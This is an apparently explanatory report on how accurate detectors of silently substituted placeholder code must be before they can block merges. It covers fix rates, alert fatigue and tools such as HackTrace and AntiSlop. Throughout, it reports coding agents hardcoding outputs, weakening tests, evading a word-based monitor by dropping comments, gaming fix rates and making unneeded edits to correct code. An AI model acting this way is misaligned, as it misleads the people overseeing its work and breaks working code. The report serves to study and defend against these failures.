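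The not-useful rate is still an incomplete measure of effective false positives, because it leaves out findings that people ignore without clicking. On an average day in the 2015 paper, Tricorder produced 93,000 findings. Developers clicked "Please fix" on 716 of them and "Not useful" on 48. Most of the others were on lines that the change had not touched, which the review software hid by default, but Google couldn't measure how many findings people had seen. A developer who has given up on an analyser probably won't click "Not useful", so the rate can stay low after people have stopped reading. Sadowski and colleagues acknowledge that developers may ignore findings silently, but they found the clicks a good guide to annoyance.

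### Alert fatigue

Repeated false alarms can make people pay less attention to later ones, which is called alert fatigue. Suppose the shop's detector raises 20 alarms a week, and two are correct. At first, a developer spends five minutes on each, or 100 minutes to find two silent substitutions. After a few weeks, the developer reasonably expects any new alarm to be wrong and starts dismissing familiar-looking ones at a glance. An alarm on an abandoned `refund_amount` looks much like the earlier ones on permitted stubs, so the developer dismisses it too. Without investigating, the developer never learns that the alarm was correct and has no reason to trust the detector more.

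False alarms waste a team's time and also reduce the number of substitutions it catches, because developers start ignoring alarms. If the detector flags 80% of the substitutions, but developers investigate only half of the alarms and can't tell in advance which are correct, the team catches 40%. A team that loosens the detector's rules to raise recall could therefore end up catching fewer substitutions.

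The evidence for this process in software development is weaker than its reputation suggests. A direct test would vary the share of false alarms that the same developers receive and measure how many correct warnings they dismiss. Neither the Microsoft and Google studies nor Johnson and colleagues did this. The Microsoft respondent's remark about the ignored analyser is an anecdote. Google's account of developers losing confidence in FindBugs is the informed recollection of people who build such tools, but Google's attempts to use FindBugs also had several other problems.

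Google measured how often developers leave accurate warnings unfixed. During a dedicated week in May 2009, hundreds of its engineers reviewed 3,954 FindBugs warnings. They filed bug reports for 44% of them, but the company fixed only 16%. Sadowski and colleagues attribute the gap to the bugs being too unimportant to fix, which is a different explanation from fatigue.

One dismissal can also hide later alarms without anybody being tired, as with the leftover suppressions that Hu and colleagues found.

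### When people put up with false alarms

Some developers keep using a detector that is often wrong. In *Rising Tolerance For Static Analysis False Positives?*, O'Callahan (2017) recalls learning as a graduate student that nobody would use an analyser with many false alarms, but later noticing people on various projects working through large numbers of them in case a few were real. The post quotes a user of a very expensive tool that missed obvious bugs and flagged correct code, apparently at random, who still thought the tool worthwhile if it caught bugs that people missed.

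O'Callahan's short blog post gives no counts or firm explanation. It also doesn't show that people enjoy such tools, and one reader who guessed which product the user meant called it "the bane of my existence". But the observation fits the even split at Microsoft between developers who wanted fewer false alarms and those who wanted more bugs found.

Both groups can be right. An alarm is worth investigating if the probability that it's correct, multiplied by the loss from missing a real problem, exceeds the value of the time needed to investigate. With a precision of 10% and five minutes per alarm, the shop spends 50 minutes for each substitution it finds. That is worthwhile if the detector finds a `charge_card` that never charges anyone, but not if it mostly finds unfinished menus in a prototype.

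The time per alarm matters as much as the precision. If each alarm took 20 minutes, like the slowest warnings at Tencent, the shop would spend more than three hours on the same detector's alarms per substitution. Engineers at Meta could dismiss a wrong alarm in a few minutes because it came as a short question about behaviour they knew. Christakis and Bird also asked developers which false alarms they would be most willing to deal with, and a small majority (55%) chose those that are easy to recognise as false over those in critical code.

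It also matters whose job it is to read the findings. Google shows some analysers' nightly results as an optional layer in its code search, but most developers don't use that layer. Sadowski and colleagues found that this works for analysers with higher false positive rates if a dedicated team sifts the results. Similarly, the shop could have one person check a noisy placeholder detector's findings before a release, so that it doesn't interrupt everyone else at each change.

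### How developers treat AI reviewers

AI reviewers now make many of the comments that static analysis tools used to make. Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk*, studied 54,713 comments by three of them in 341 Python projects on GitHub. They counted a comment as resolved if somebody had marked its discussion as resolved:

| Reviewer | Comments | Resolved |
|---|---|---|
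| Copilot | 45,668 | 72.9% |
| Cursor | 6,778 | 67.2% |
| Codex | 2,267 | 54.8% |

These rates suggest that developers have not abandoned AI reviewers, but the rates don't measure precision. A developer can mark a discussion as resolved just to clear it away. An unresolved comment may also have been useful. In 114 of the 470 unresolved discussions that the researchers read, the developer had accepted the comment without marking the discussion as resolved. Cynthia and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which 60% to 70% of LLM comments remained unresolved, so the rates vary a lot between settings.

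Developers usually leave unresolved comments unanswered. Of the 15,652 in the study, only 1,056 received a reply. A comment without a reply may have been wrong, unimportant or unread. Without replies, the builder of the reviewer learns nothing from most of its failures, whereas Google's "Not useful" button let developers report some of them.

When developers explained a rejection, their most common reason was that the code was intentional. They gave this reason in 112 of the 470 discussions, compared with 67 in which the comment was incorrect. Experienced members of the project gave 81 of the 112 explanations, probably because they knew about decisions that the code didn't show. A placeholder detector has the same problem with the flat-rate `shipping_cost`.

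Some discussions were about placeholders. In one, the AI reviewer pointed out that some buttons for bulk actions were empty. The developer agreed and planned to return to them after learning more about the part of the server they depended on. In another, a developer accepted a display fault for now because nobody had settled the page's design, and mentioned a TODO that recorded this. Both comments were accurate, but neither led to an immediate change.

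Many unwanted findings don't prove that a reviewer is usually wrong. *PROBE* (2026) asked coding agents to find bugs in whole projects and compared their findings with the bugs maintainers later fixed. No combination of model and settings exceeded 8.1% precision by this measure. But *PROBE* warns that the other findings were not necessarily incorrect, because agents tend to report different kinds of bugs from those maintainers fix. For a maintainer with little time, unwanted findings may still have much the same effect as incorrect ones.

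Many teams are short of time. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, November 2026) reports on a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, conducted by LeadDev, a publisher for software managers. Of the respondents, 45% named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software, and 74% said that a person always or usually verifies what an AI reviewer flags, so on most of these teams a false alarm still takes human attention.

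CodeRabbit, which sponsored the survey, sells AI code review and so has an interest in the conclusion that people can't keep up. Other research partly supports that conclusion. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations, in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for human-written code. It also cites a finding that many AI-generated pull requests receive no review.

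LLM judges may also lose developers' trust if their results change from one run to the next. Developers at Microsoft disliked analysers that did this, because they couldn't tell whether they had fixed a problem. The judge that Deshpande and colleagues tested was inconsistent in the same way. If an alarm disappears when a developer reruns the detector on the same code, the developer may reasonably doubt the next alarm too.

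### When an agent acts on a false alarm

A person usually ignores a false alarm, but an agent may act on it. If the detector reports that `print_label` is unimplemented, although the ticket leaves it to the warehouse team, an agent told to clear all alarms could invent a label format and write the function. If the detector flags the flat-rate `shipping_cost`, the agent could invent a price table based on weight, and the shop would charge customers prices that nobody had chosen. The agent would have replaced correct code with a silent substitution, which might well pass the detector because it no longer returns a constant.

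People can make the same kind of mistake. Google's chapter cautions that a developer might respond to a warning about unused code by calling it, which would run untested code. But developers often know why the code is there, while an agent may have only the warning to go on.

Several experiments in 2026 found that agents often change correct code when something suggests it is wrong. This gives good reason to expect that agents will also change intentional stubs that a detector wrongly reports, although no study cited here tested that case.

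In *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026) gave agents 200 reports of bugs that were already fixed. The correct response was to leave the program alone, although the agents could add tests or documentation. Across five models, the agents made unnecessary changes in 35% to 65% of cases. Some did so even after recognising that the bug was gone.

The problem persists in more recent models. Bui (2026), in *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents*, had a simulated user complain about working code without giving an example of a failure. Four Gemini models, including Gemini 4.0 Argon, made unnecessary edits after 56% to 80% of these complaints. Most of the edits broke nothing, but Argon broke a working requirement after 7.9% of the mistaken complaints. An unwanted implementation of `print_label` might not break anything either,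 but somebody would still have to review it and perhaps remove it.

Wynter gave two Claude models review comments from Copilot, an AI reviewer, on five pull requests without planted defects. Each model edited the code in 12 of 15 runs. Some comments may have been reasonable suggestions about quality, so the edits may not all have been responses to false alarms. When the checker from Wynter's company reported nothing, three Claude models left the code alone in all 75 runs, but their instructions were to fix only what it reported, so they had nothing to do.

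Agents may also follow an outdated document over working code. In *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026), Codex CLI rewrote existing code to match an outdated instruction file in 20 of 80 runs. The project's original tests then failed in 17 of those 20. Claude Code never rewrote existing code in this experiment, and Codex CLI stopped doing so after the researchers added one sentence to its instructions.

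Google's way of counting false positives becomes unreliable when agents respond to the alarms. If an agent implements every stub that the detector reports, each alarm leads to an action, so the detector appears to have no effective false positives. A team would have to compare the agent's changes with the tickets to find out how many alarms were correct.

Better instructions reduce unnecessary changes. Gloaguen and colleagues told agents to reproduce the reported bug first, then fix it, or leave the code alone if there was nothing to fix. This raised the share of cases in which GPT-5.4 mini correctly left the code alone from 60.5% to 88.5%. When the instructions told it to reproduce the bug but didn't mention that it could leave the code alone, the share fell to 47.5%. But the first instruction also made agents too passive. When an earlier fix was incomplete or wrong, GPT-5.4 mini left the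 code unchanged in 93.6% of cases, up from 77.3%.

Bui had the agent write down what it had checked, and how confident it was, *before* reading the user's reply. This lowered the share of mistaken complaints that led to unnecessary edits to between 23% and 50%. Timing mattered in a separate test, where agents received mistaken criticism of finished reports and calculations that were already good enough to pass. The agents spoiled 54.7% of this work without any record, 45.3% with a record written after reading the criticism, and 12.0% with one written beforehand.

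An agent at the shop could keep a similar record while building the returns module, noting that the ticket permits stubs for `print_label` and `notify_warehouse` but requires a working `refund_amount`. If the detector later flags all three, the agent has a reason to leave the two permitted stubs alone and finish `refund_amount`.

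## How accurate must a detector be to block a merge?

Developers can ignore a mistaken comment, but a mistaken block holds up finished work until somebody overrides it. How accurate a detector must be to block merges depends on how common silent substitution is and how much harm each kind of mistake does.

### Nine correct alarms and fifty false ones

The base rate is the share of changes that are silent substitutions. Suppose, for illustration, that the base rate is 1% and that the detector has 90% recall and flags 5% of honest changes. Out of 1,000 changes, 10 are substitutions, and the detector flags nine of them. It also flags about 50 of the 990 honest changes. Nine of the roughly 59 flags are correct, so precision is about 15%.

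The general formula, with *b* for the base rate, *r* for recall and *a* for the share of honest changes that raise an alarm, is:

```text
precision = (b × r) / (b × r + (1 − b) × a)
```

To reach 90% precision, the detector can raise only one false alarm for its nine correct ones. That is a false positive rate of one in 990, or about 0.1%, so it would have to raise one-fiftieth as many false alarms without losing recall.

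A higher base rate makes this much easier. The next table keeps recall at 90%, and its base rates are again only examples.

| Substitutions per 1,000 changes | Precision with alarms on 5% of honest changes | Alarms on honest changes that allow 90% precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.01% |
| 10 | 15% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 67% | 1.1% |
| 300 | 89% | 4.3% |

The same detector could therefore be nearly useless for one team and good for another whose agent silently substitutes code more often. Its precision also falls as agents improve, because there are fewer substitutions to find while legitimate changes still trigger false alarms.

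The phrase "5% false positives" is ambiguous. The Microsoft developers who accepted 5% meant the share of *alarms* that are false, which corresponds to a precision of 95%. Researchers usually mean the share of *honest changes* that raise an alarm. If 1% of changes are dishonest and the detector catches 90% of them, a 5% rate in this second sense gives a precision of 15%. In *EvilGenie*, GPT-5 flagged about 1% of honest solutions. Under the same assumptions, more than half of its alarms would be false.

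Detectors also tend to report on single functions, whereas a merge gate blocks a whole change. If a rule wrongly flags one legitimate function in 1,000, a change with 20 legitimate functions has about a 2% chance of at least one false alarm, assuming the errors are independent.

To be 95% confident that a detector's false-alarm rate is below the 0.1% target, a team would have to run it on about 3,000 honest changes without a false alarm. After only 100 such changes with no alarms, the true rate could still be almost 3%.

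### When blocking is worth the cost

A 90% precision threshold is arbitrary. Let *p* be the probability that an alarm is correct, *F* the loss from wrongly blocking a change, and *M* the loss from missing a substitution. A correct block adds no loss, because somebody had to write the missing code anyway.

```text
expected loss from blocking        = (1 − p) × F
expected loss from letting it pass = p × M

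block when p × M > (1 − p) × F, which means p > F / (F + M)
```

Suppose a wrong block costs a shop €50 in checking time and delay, while a missed `charge_card` that charges nobody lets €5,000 worth of goods go out before anyone notices. Blocking saves money if more than 50 / 5,050, or about 1%, of alarms are correct, so the shop should block flagged changes even when only 15% are. At that rate, if the detector wrongly blocked about 50 of 1,000 payment changes and correctly blocked nine, the shop would spend about €2,500 on wrong blocks and avoid €45,000 in losses.

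Suppose instead that an internal script lists slow-selling products for the stock manager, who would notice a fake list within a day, at a cost of €25. The threshold is now 50 / 75, or 67%. Blocking at 15% precision would cost the same €2,500 but save only €225.

The shop can also let the change through with a comment. Suppose reading a comment costs €5 and developers act on half of the correct ones. The table compares the expected loss per alarm when the alarm has a 15% chance of being correct. It includes a third piece of code, a map of pickup points that would cost €200 if it were fake.

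| Code | No action | Comment | Block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment function | €750 | €380 | €42.50 |
| Pickup map | €30 | €20 | €42.50 |
| Internal script | €3.75 | €6.90 | €42.50 |

Each row has a different best choice, so a single setting for the whole repository would be wrong for at least two of the three. The shop should block the payment change, comment on the map and leave the script alone.

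The rule applies to the probability that a particular alarm is correct, which can differ a lot from the detector's average. An alarm on a new `NotImplementedError` outside the ticket's list of permitted stubs is much more likely to be correct than an alarm on a function that returns 30. A team that tracks accuracy separately for each pattern can block merges on some patterns and comment on the rest.

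If tests would catch four out of five fake payment functions anyway, a miss by the detector costs only a fifth as much on average. A wrong block can cost much more than €50, because false alarms make developers less attentive and an agent may change correct code to get past the gate. If a bad change to the payment code would cost as much as a missed substitution, *F* equals *M* and the threshold rises to 50%.

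### Recall when false alarms are rare

*HACKTRACE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, October 2026) measured how a detector performs when it may flag at most one in 1,000 honest changes. Many studies report only one overall score, which doesn't show this. *HACKTRACE* tested detection of coding agents that cheat by weakening tests, hardcoding expected outputs or treating the visible test cases specially. Hardcoding is the closest of these to silent substitution.

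The agent ran on Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and had up to three attempts at each programming-contest problem. It could edit the tests in some runs and only read them in others. The prompts told it to pass "by any means necessary", so about a fifth of the 40,552 runs in the test set contained a shortcut. GPT-5.4 labelled most of the runs, using the problem, the files and the test results.

HackTrace reads the model's internal states, the numbers it computes while writing code. Small classifiers turn these into a score, and the best version adds simple features of the finished files, such as whether expected outputs appear in the code. Raising the alarm threshold on this score reduces false alarms but also lowers recall:

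| Detector | Recall with alarms on 0.1% of honest runs | 1% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| HackTrace, states and file features | 91.8% | 99.3% | 99.9% |
| Probe that asks the model whether it was truthful and reads its states | 85.8% | 90.9% | 99.1% |
| 22 features of the finished files alone | 44.0% | 74.6% | 93.6% |

At a base rate of 1%, HackTrace's precision would be about 90% at the strictest threshold, 50% at the middle one and 17% at the loosest. So the 0.1% target is achievable, at least in this setting.

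The best threshold depends on how much a missed substitution costs. For every 1,000 changes, raising the false-positive rate from 0.1% to 1% would catch 0.75 more substitutions and add about nine wrong blocks. With the shop's costs, those wrong blocks would cost about €450, while the extra catches would save €3,750 on payment functions but only €150 on the pickup map.

Jiang and colleagues also tested a plain LLM judge, Qwen3-8B with a yes/no question about shortcuts. It caught 68.4% of shortcuts when it flagged 1% of honest runs. Most of its misses involved edited tests. When the agent couldn't edit the tests and its solution passed them, the judge caught 94.6% of shortcuts and flagged 0.1% of honest runs. A small model with a good question may be enough to spot hardcoded answers to a clear problem.

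### A threshold that moved

A base rate of one fifth is far higher than most teams would expect, so Jiang and colleagues also generated runs without encouraging the agent to cheat. The agent took shortcuts in 37 of 4,000 runs (0.9%) when it couldn't edit the tests and in 593 of 3,040 runs (19.5%) when it could, so an agent's permissions can evidently change the base rate about twentyfold.

They applied the earlier thresholds to these runs without adjusting them. The results cover versions of HackTrace that read only internal states. At the threshold that had flagged 1% of honest runs before, one version flagged about 0.1% of honest runs with read-only tests and 3.0% with editable ones. With read-only tests, it caught 27 of the 37 shortcuts and raised roughly four false alarms, a precision of nearly 90%. At the stricter threshold, it caught only 17 of the 37.

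This is good news for low base rates, although 37 shortcuts are too few for a precise estimate. It also shows that a threshold set on one kind of work can produce 30 times as many false alarms on another. At a base rate of 1%, a false-alarm rate of 3.0% would reduce precision to about 20%. A team that adopts a published threshold therefore can't assume that its own honest changes will raise alarms at the published rate.

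A team using a commercial agent usually can't use HackTrace, because it can't read the model's internal states. Contest problems are also unusually clear, and Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet measured the detector's accuracy on deployed agents.

### Attempted or successful shortcuts

The score also depends on what counts as a real case. If an agent deletes a failing test but another test still fails, Jiang and colleagues call this an attempted shortcut. They call a shortcut successful only if the solution also passes the visible tests and fails a hidden set.

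Of the test runs where the agent could edit the tests, 2,478 contained an attempt, but only 333 of those succeeded. A detector that flagged every attempt and nothing else would have 100% precision if attempts count as real cases. If only successes count, its precision would be 13%, because 2,145 of its alarms would be false.

The choice of labels also affects training. Jiang and colleagues trained detectors on each set of labels and measured how often an attempted shortcut scored higher than an honest run on the same problem. Guessing would give 50%. The figure was between 95% and nearly 100% for detectors trained on attempts, and between 13% and 65% for those trained on successes. Several of the latter were worse than guessing because their training data had labelled most attempts as harmless. The difference was much smaller when the agent couldn't edit the tests.

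Either definition is defensible for a merge gate. A change that fails its tests won't merge anyway, so the detector adds the most when it catches substitutions that pass. But if the agent leaves `refund_amount` empty and an unrelated test fails, the team would still want to know about the refund before the agent fixes that test and tries again. A team comparing two detectors' precision should first check that both figures use the same definition.

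Errors in the labels matter more as the target gets stricter. A person rechecked 305 of the runs and agreed with the labels on 97%. In two of the nine disagreements, a solution was labelled a shortcut because it printed a constant, but that constant was the correct answer for every input. A detector that correctly passes such a solution is scored as missing a shortcut, and one that wrongly flags it is scored as correct. When only one honest run in 1,000 may be flagged, a few mislabelled constants can distort the result.

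### AI-SLOP Detector

Several tools can already block merges of AI-written code. The documentation of *AI-SLOP Detector*, an analyser by Flamehaven Labs, lists 27 patterns. `pass_placeholder` and `ellipsis_placeholder` detect empty bodies, `return_constant_stub` detects functions that return a constant, and `interface_only_class` detects classes that only declare methods.

The tool combines its patterns with measurements of each file, such as the share of lines that contain logic and the share of imports that the code uses. The result is a "deficit score", in which 70 or more is critical. Teams can choose from three modes:

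| Mode | Effect |
|---|---|
| Soft | Reports findings but never fails the build |
| Hard | Fails the build at a score of 70, at three critical patterns, or on either of two other measurements |
| Quarantine | Becomes stricter with repeat offenders after three violations |

Soft mode is advisory, so it suits a detector whose precision is unknown. In hard mode, a long, well-written file with one fake `charge_card` could pass, because under the published formula one critical pattern in an otherwise perfect file adds about five points, plus a separate penalty for the pattern. A file that uses fewer than half of its imports can fail even if it contains no placeholder. Neither result follows the rule about costs, because the score doesn't depend on what the code is for.

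Quarantine mode treats repeated violations as evidence of a problem. That makes sense for a careless contributor, but a legitimate constant triggers the same pattern on every scan. If each scan of the flat-rate `shipping_cost` counts as a violation, the tool will become stricter about a function that was always correct.

The release notes show that the developers had to allow for legitimate stubs. Version 3.1.0 added the constant-return pattern, and version 3.4.1 exempted files of protocol and abstract-class stubs from the pattern checks. Exempting whole files is broad, and an agent asked to implement refunds might pass those checks by writing only an abstract `CardPayments` class.

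The tool also adjusts its own scoring. It records an improvement when a developer commits a fix after a flag, and a *candidate* false positive when the developer ignores the flag. The false positive is only a candidate because developers also ignore accurate flags when they are busy. After at least five events of each kind, the tool can change the weights of its measurements for that project. Version 3.4.0 began to track false positives separately for each rule, which a team needs to decide which patterns should block a merge.

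These commits, which the documentation describes as human judgement, may now come from an agent. The tool comes with an add-on for Claude Code in which the agent scans the code, patches it, scans it again and recalibrates the tool. If the agent replaces the flat 5.00 with an invented price table and commits it, the tool could record a false alarm as an improvement.

The documentation gives no precision, recall or false alarm rate on real code. *AI Slop Detector v2.6.1 Self-Audit*, a blog post by Yun about an earlier version, describes planting three bad files in the tool's own repository. An empty file scored 100, a file with structural faults about 71 and a file of buzzwords and bad patterns about 97, while the project as a whole scored a clean 20. The tool therefore reacts to obvious cases, but even if the three files were a random sample of real placeholders, catching all of them would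 be compatible with a recall below 40%. Yun presents the tool as a signal for reviewers and asks readers to send in false positives, which is a more modest aim than hard mode suggests.

### AntiSlop's zero false positives

AntiSlop searches code in many languages for signs of unfinished work. Its *Introduction* makes a much stronger claim, promising "Zero false positives" for the default core profile. The description of *antislop 0.3.0* lists the profile's contents as "TODO, FIXME, Stubs" and recommends it for blocking builds.

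The empty function behind the shop's `carrier-dates` flag is enough to test the claim. It contains a comment beginning with `TODO:`, the first of AntiSlop's published placeholder patterns, so the core profile should report it. If the request was only to set up the flag, the report is a false positive. The bike courier's `todo!`, which cites an open ticket, is a similar case, since AntiSlop's demonstration marks a Rust function containing only `todo!()` as critical.

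The claim is true only in the narrower sense that when AntiSlop reports a TODO, the code contains one. The tool's documentation treats every such comment as a gap between what somebody intended and what they built, but there is no such gap when somebody asked for a skeleton.

AntiSlop's developers have also had to exempt some of their own code. The settings AntiSlop uses to scan itself exclude its tests, its examples and several source files that quote the patterns it searches for. They also exclude a folder because of "TODO comments for future implementation", so the developers evidently consider some of their own TODO comments acceptable. These settings use the broader standard profile, and the core profile might not report every excluded file, but it does cover TODO comments.

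AntiSlop reports failure if it has even one finding. The suggested setup for GitHub scans the entire source folder, so an old TODO in one file could block an unrelated change in another.

The tool also misses a lot, including the two-line `shipping_cost`, which contains none of the listed words. The *antislop* documentation describes the stub category as "Empty functions near placeholder comments", so an agent might avoid an alarm by leaving out the comment. Jiang and colleagues saw something like this when they trained an agent with a penalty from a detector that used only the words in the agent's files. After 240 training steps, the detector missed 339 of 344 shortcuts, and the agent's code had lost most of its comments.

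AntiSlop's *Quality Assurance Strategy* reports 90 tests that run 89.25% of the tool's lines. These tests check that the program works as designed, but they don't measure how often a TODO in somebody else's project is legitimate. Neither AntiSlop nor AI-SLOP Detector publishes precision or recall measured on real changes, so a team can't calculate from either tool's documentation whether blocking merges would be worthwhile.

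### Fix rates at Amazon

A team can run a detector in advisory mode and measure its performance, usually by the fix rate, which is the share of alarms that developers respond to by changing the code. In *Long-term Static Analysis Rule Quality Monitoring Using True Negatives*, Luo, Mukherjee and colleagues examined fix rates at Amazon, where CodeGuru Reviewer comments on changed lines during code review. They consider precision and recall impossible to measure on industrial code because nobody knows the correct verdict for every line.

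In their version, a rule counts as fixed in a review if it raised an alarm on some draft of the change but none on the final one. If developers fix only two of its three alarms, the rule counts as not fixed. A very low fix rate is a useful warning that a rule is wrong or that developers can't act on its alarms.

But the fix rate also depends on how easy the repair is. Developers can usually remove a hardcoded password at once, but replacing a weak encryption method may take months because other programs rely on it. The fix rate also depends on when developers see the alarm. Luo and colleagues cite Facebook, where the fix rate rose from about 20% to over 70% when developers saw the same findings during code review instead of afterwards, even though the findings were no more accurate.

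Luo and colleagues followed developers for up to 12 months after their first alarm from one of five rules. The rules' fix rates started at different levels but all settled at around 20%, so they could no longer be used to tell good rules from bad ones. Developers who agreed with a rule learned to write code that satisfied it and stopped getting alarms, so the remaining alarms went mainly to developers who disagreed.

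Luo and colleagues also counted true negatives, meaning later changes that used the relevant feature and raised no alarm. For example, one rule checks that Java programs close the lists of files they open. Of 246 developers who got an alarm from it, 62 later wrote more code of that kind, and 48 of those 62 got it right the first time. For the rules at the top of the ranking, about half of the developers wrote correct code after their first alarm, compared with about 10% for the rule at the bottom. Luo and colleagues describe this as an experiment without statistically significant results, and it covers only rules about the misuse of particular features.

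True negatives are harder to use for placeholders. Almost any function could be a stub, so it isn't clear which functions without an alarm should count as true negatives. The thirty-line `shipping_cost` with an empty price table would count as a success, because a rule about constant returns doesn't flag it. A coding agent may also retain nothing between sessions, so a drop in alarms could just mean that the team switched models.

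The fix rate can mislead for placeholders because an alarm can disappear without anybody writing the missing code. An agent can delete the TODO, remove `refund_amount` or make it return 0.0, and each would count as a fix. A merge gate makes this worse because nobody can merge until the alarm is gone, so the fix rate approaches 100% whether or not the alarms are correct.

The shop should therefore measure precision before it starts blocking, by comparing a random sample of alarms with their tickets. If 90 out of 100 alarms are correct, the true precision is probably between 83% and 94%. For payment functions, where the threshold is 1%, a much smaller sample would be enough. A more precise detector takes longer to check because it raises fewer alarms. At a base rate of 1%, the noisy detector from the first example produces 100 alarms in about 1,700 changes, but one with 90% precision needs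 about 10,000.

Recall is harder to measure, because the missed substitutions are among the changes that raised no alarm. In the first example, one missed substitution is among more than 900 such changes. Instead of reading them all, the shop can make a separate copy of the code, replace some finished functions that have clear tickets with fixed values or empty bodies, and count how many the detector finds. It should include some substitutions that look like real work, such as a price calculation with an empty rate table. Otherwise the test will only measure how well the detector finds easy ones.
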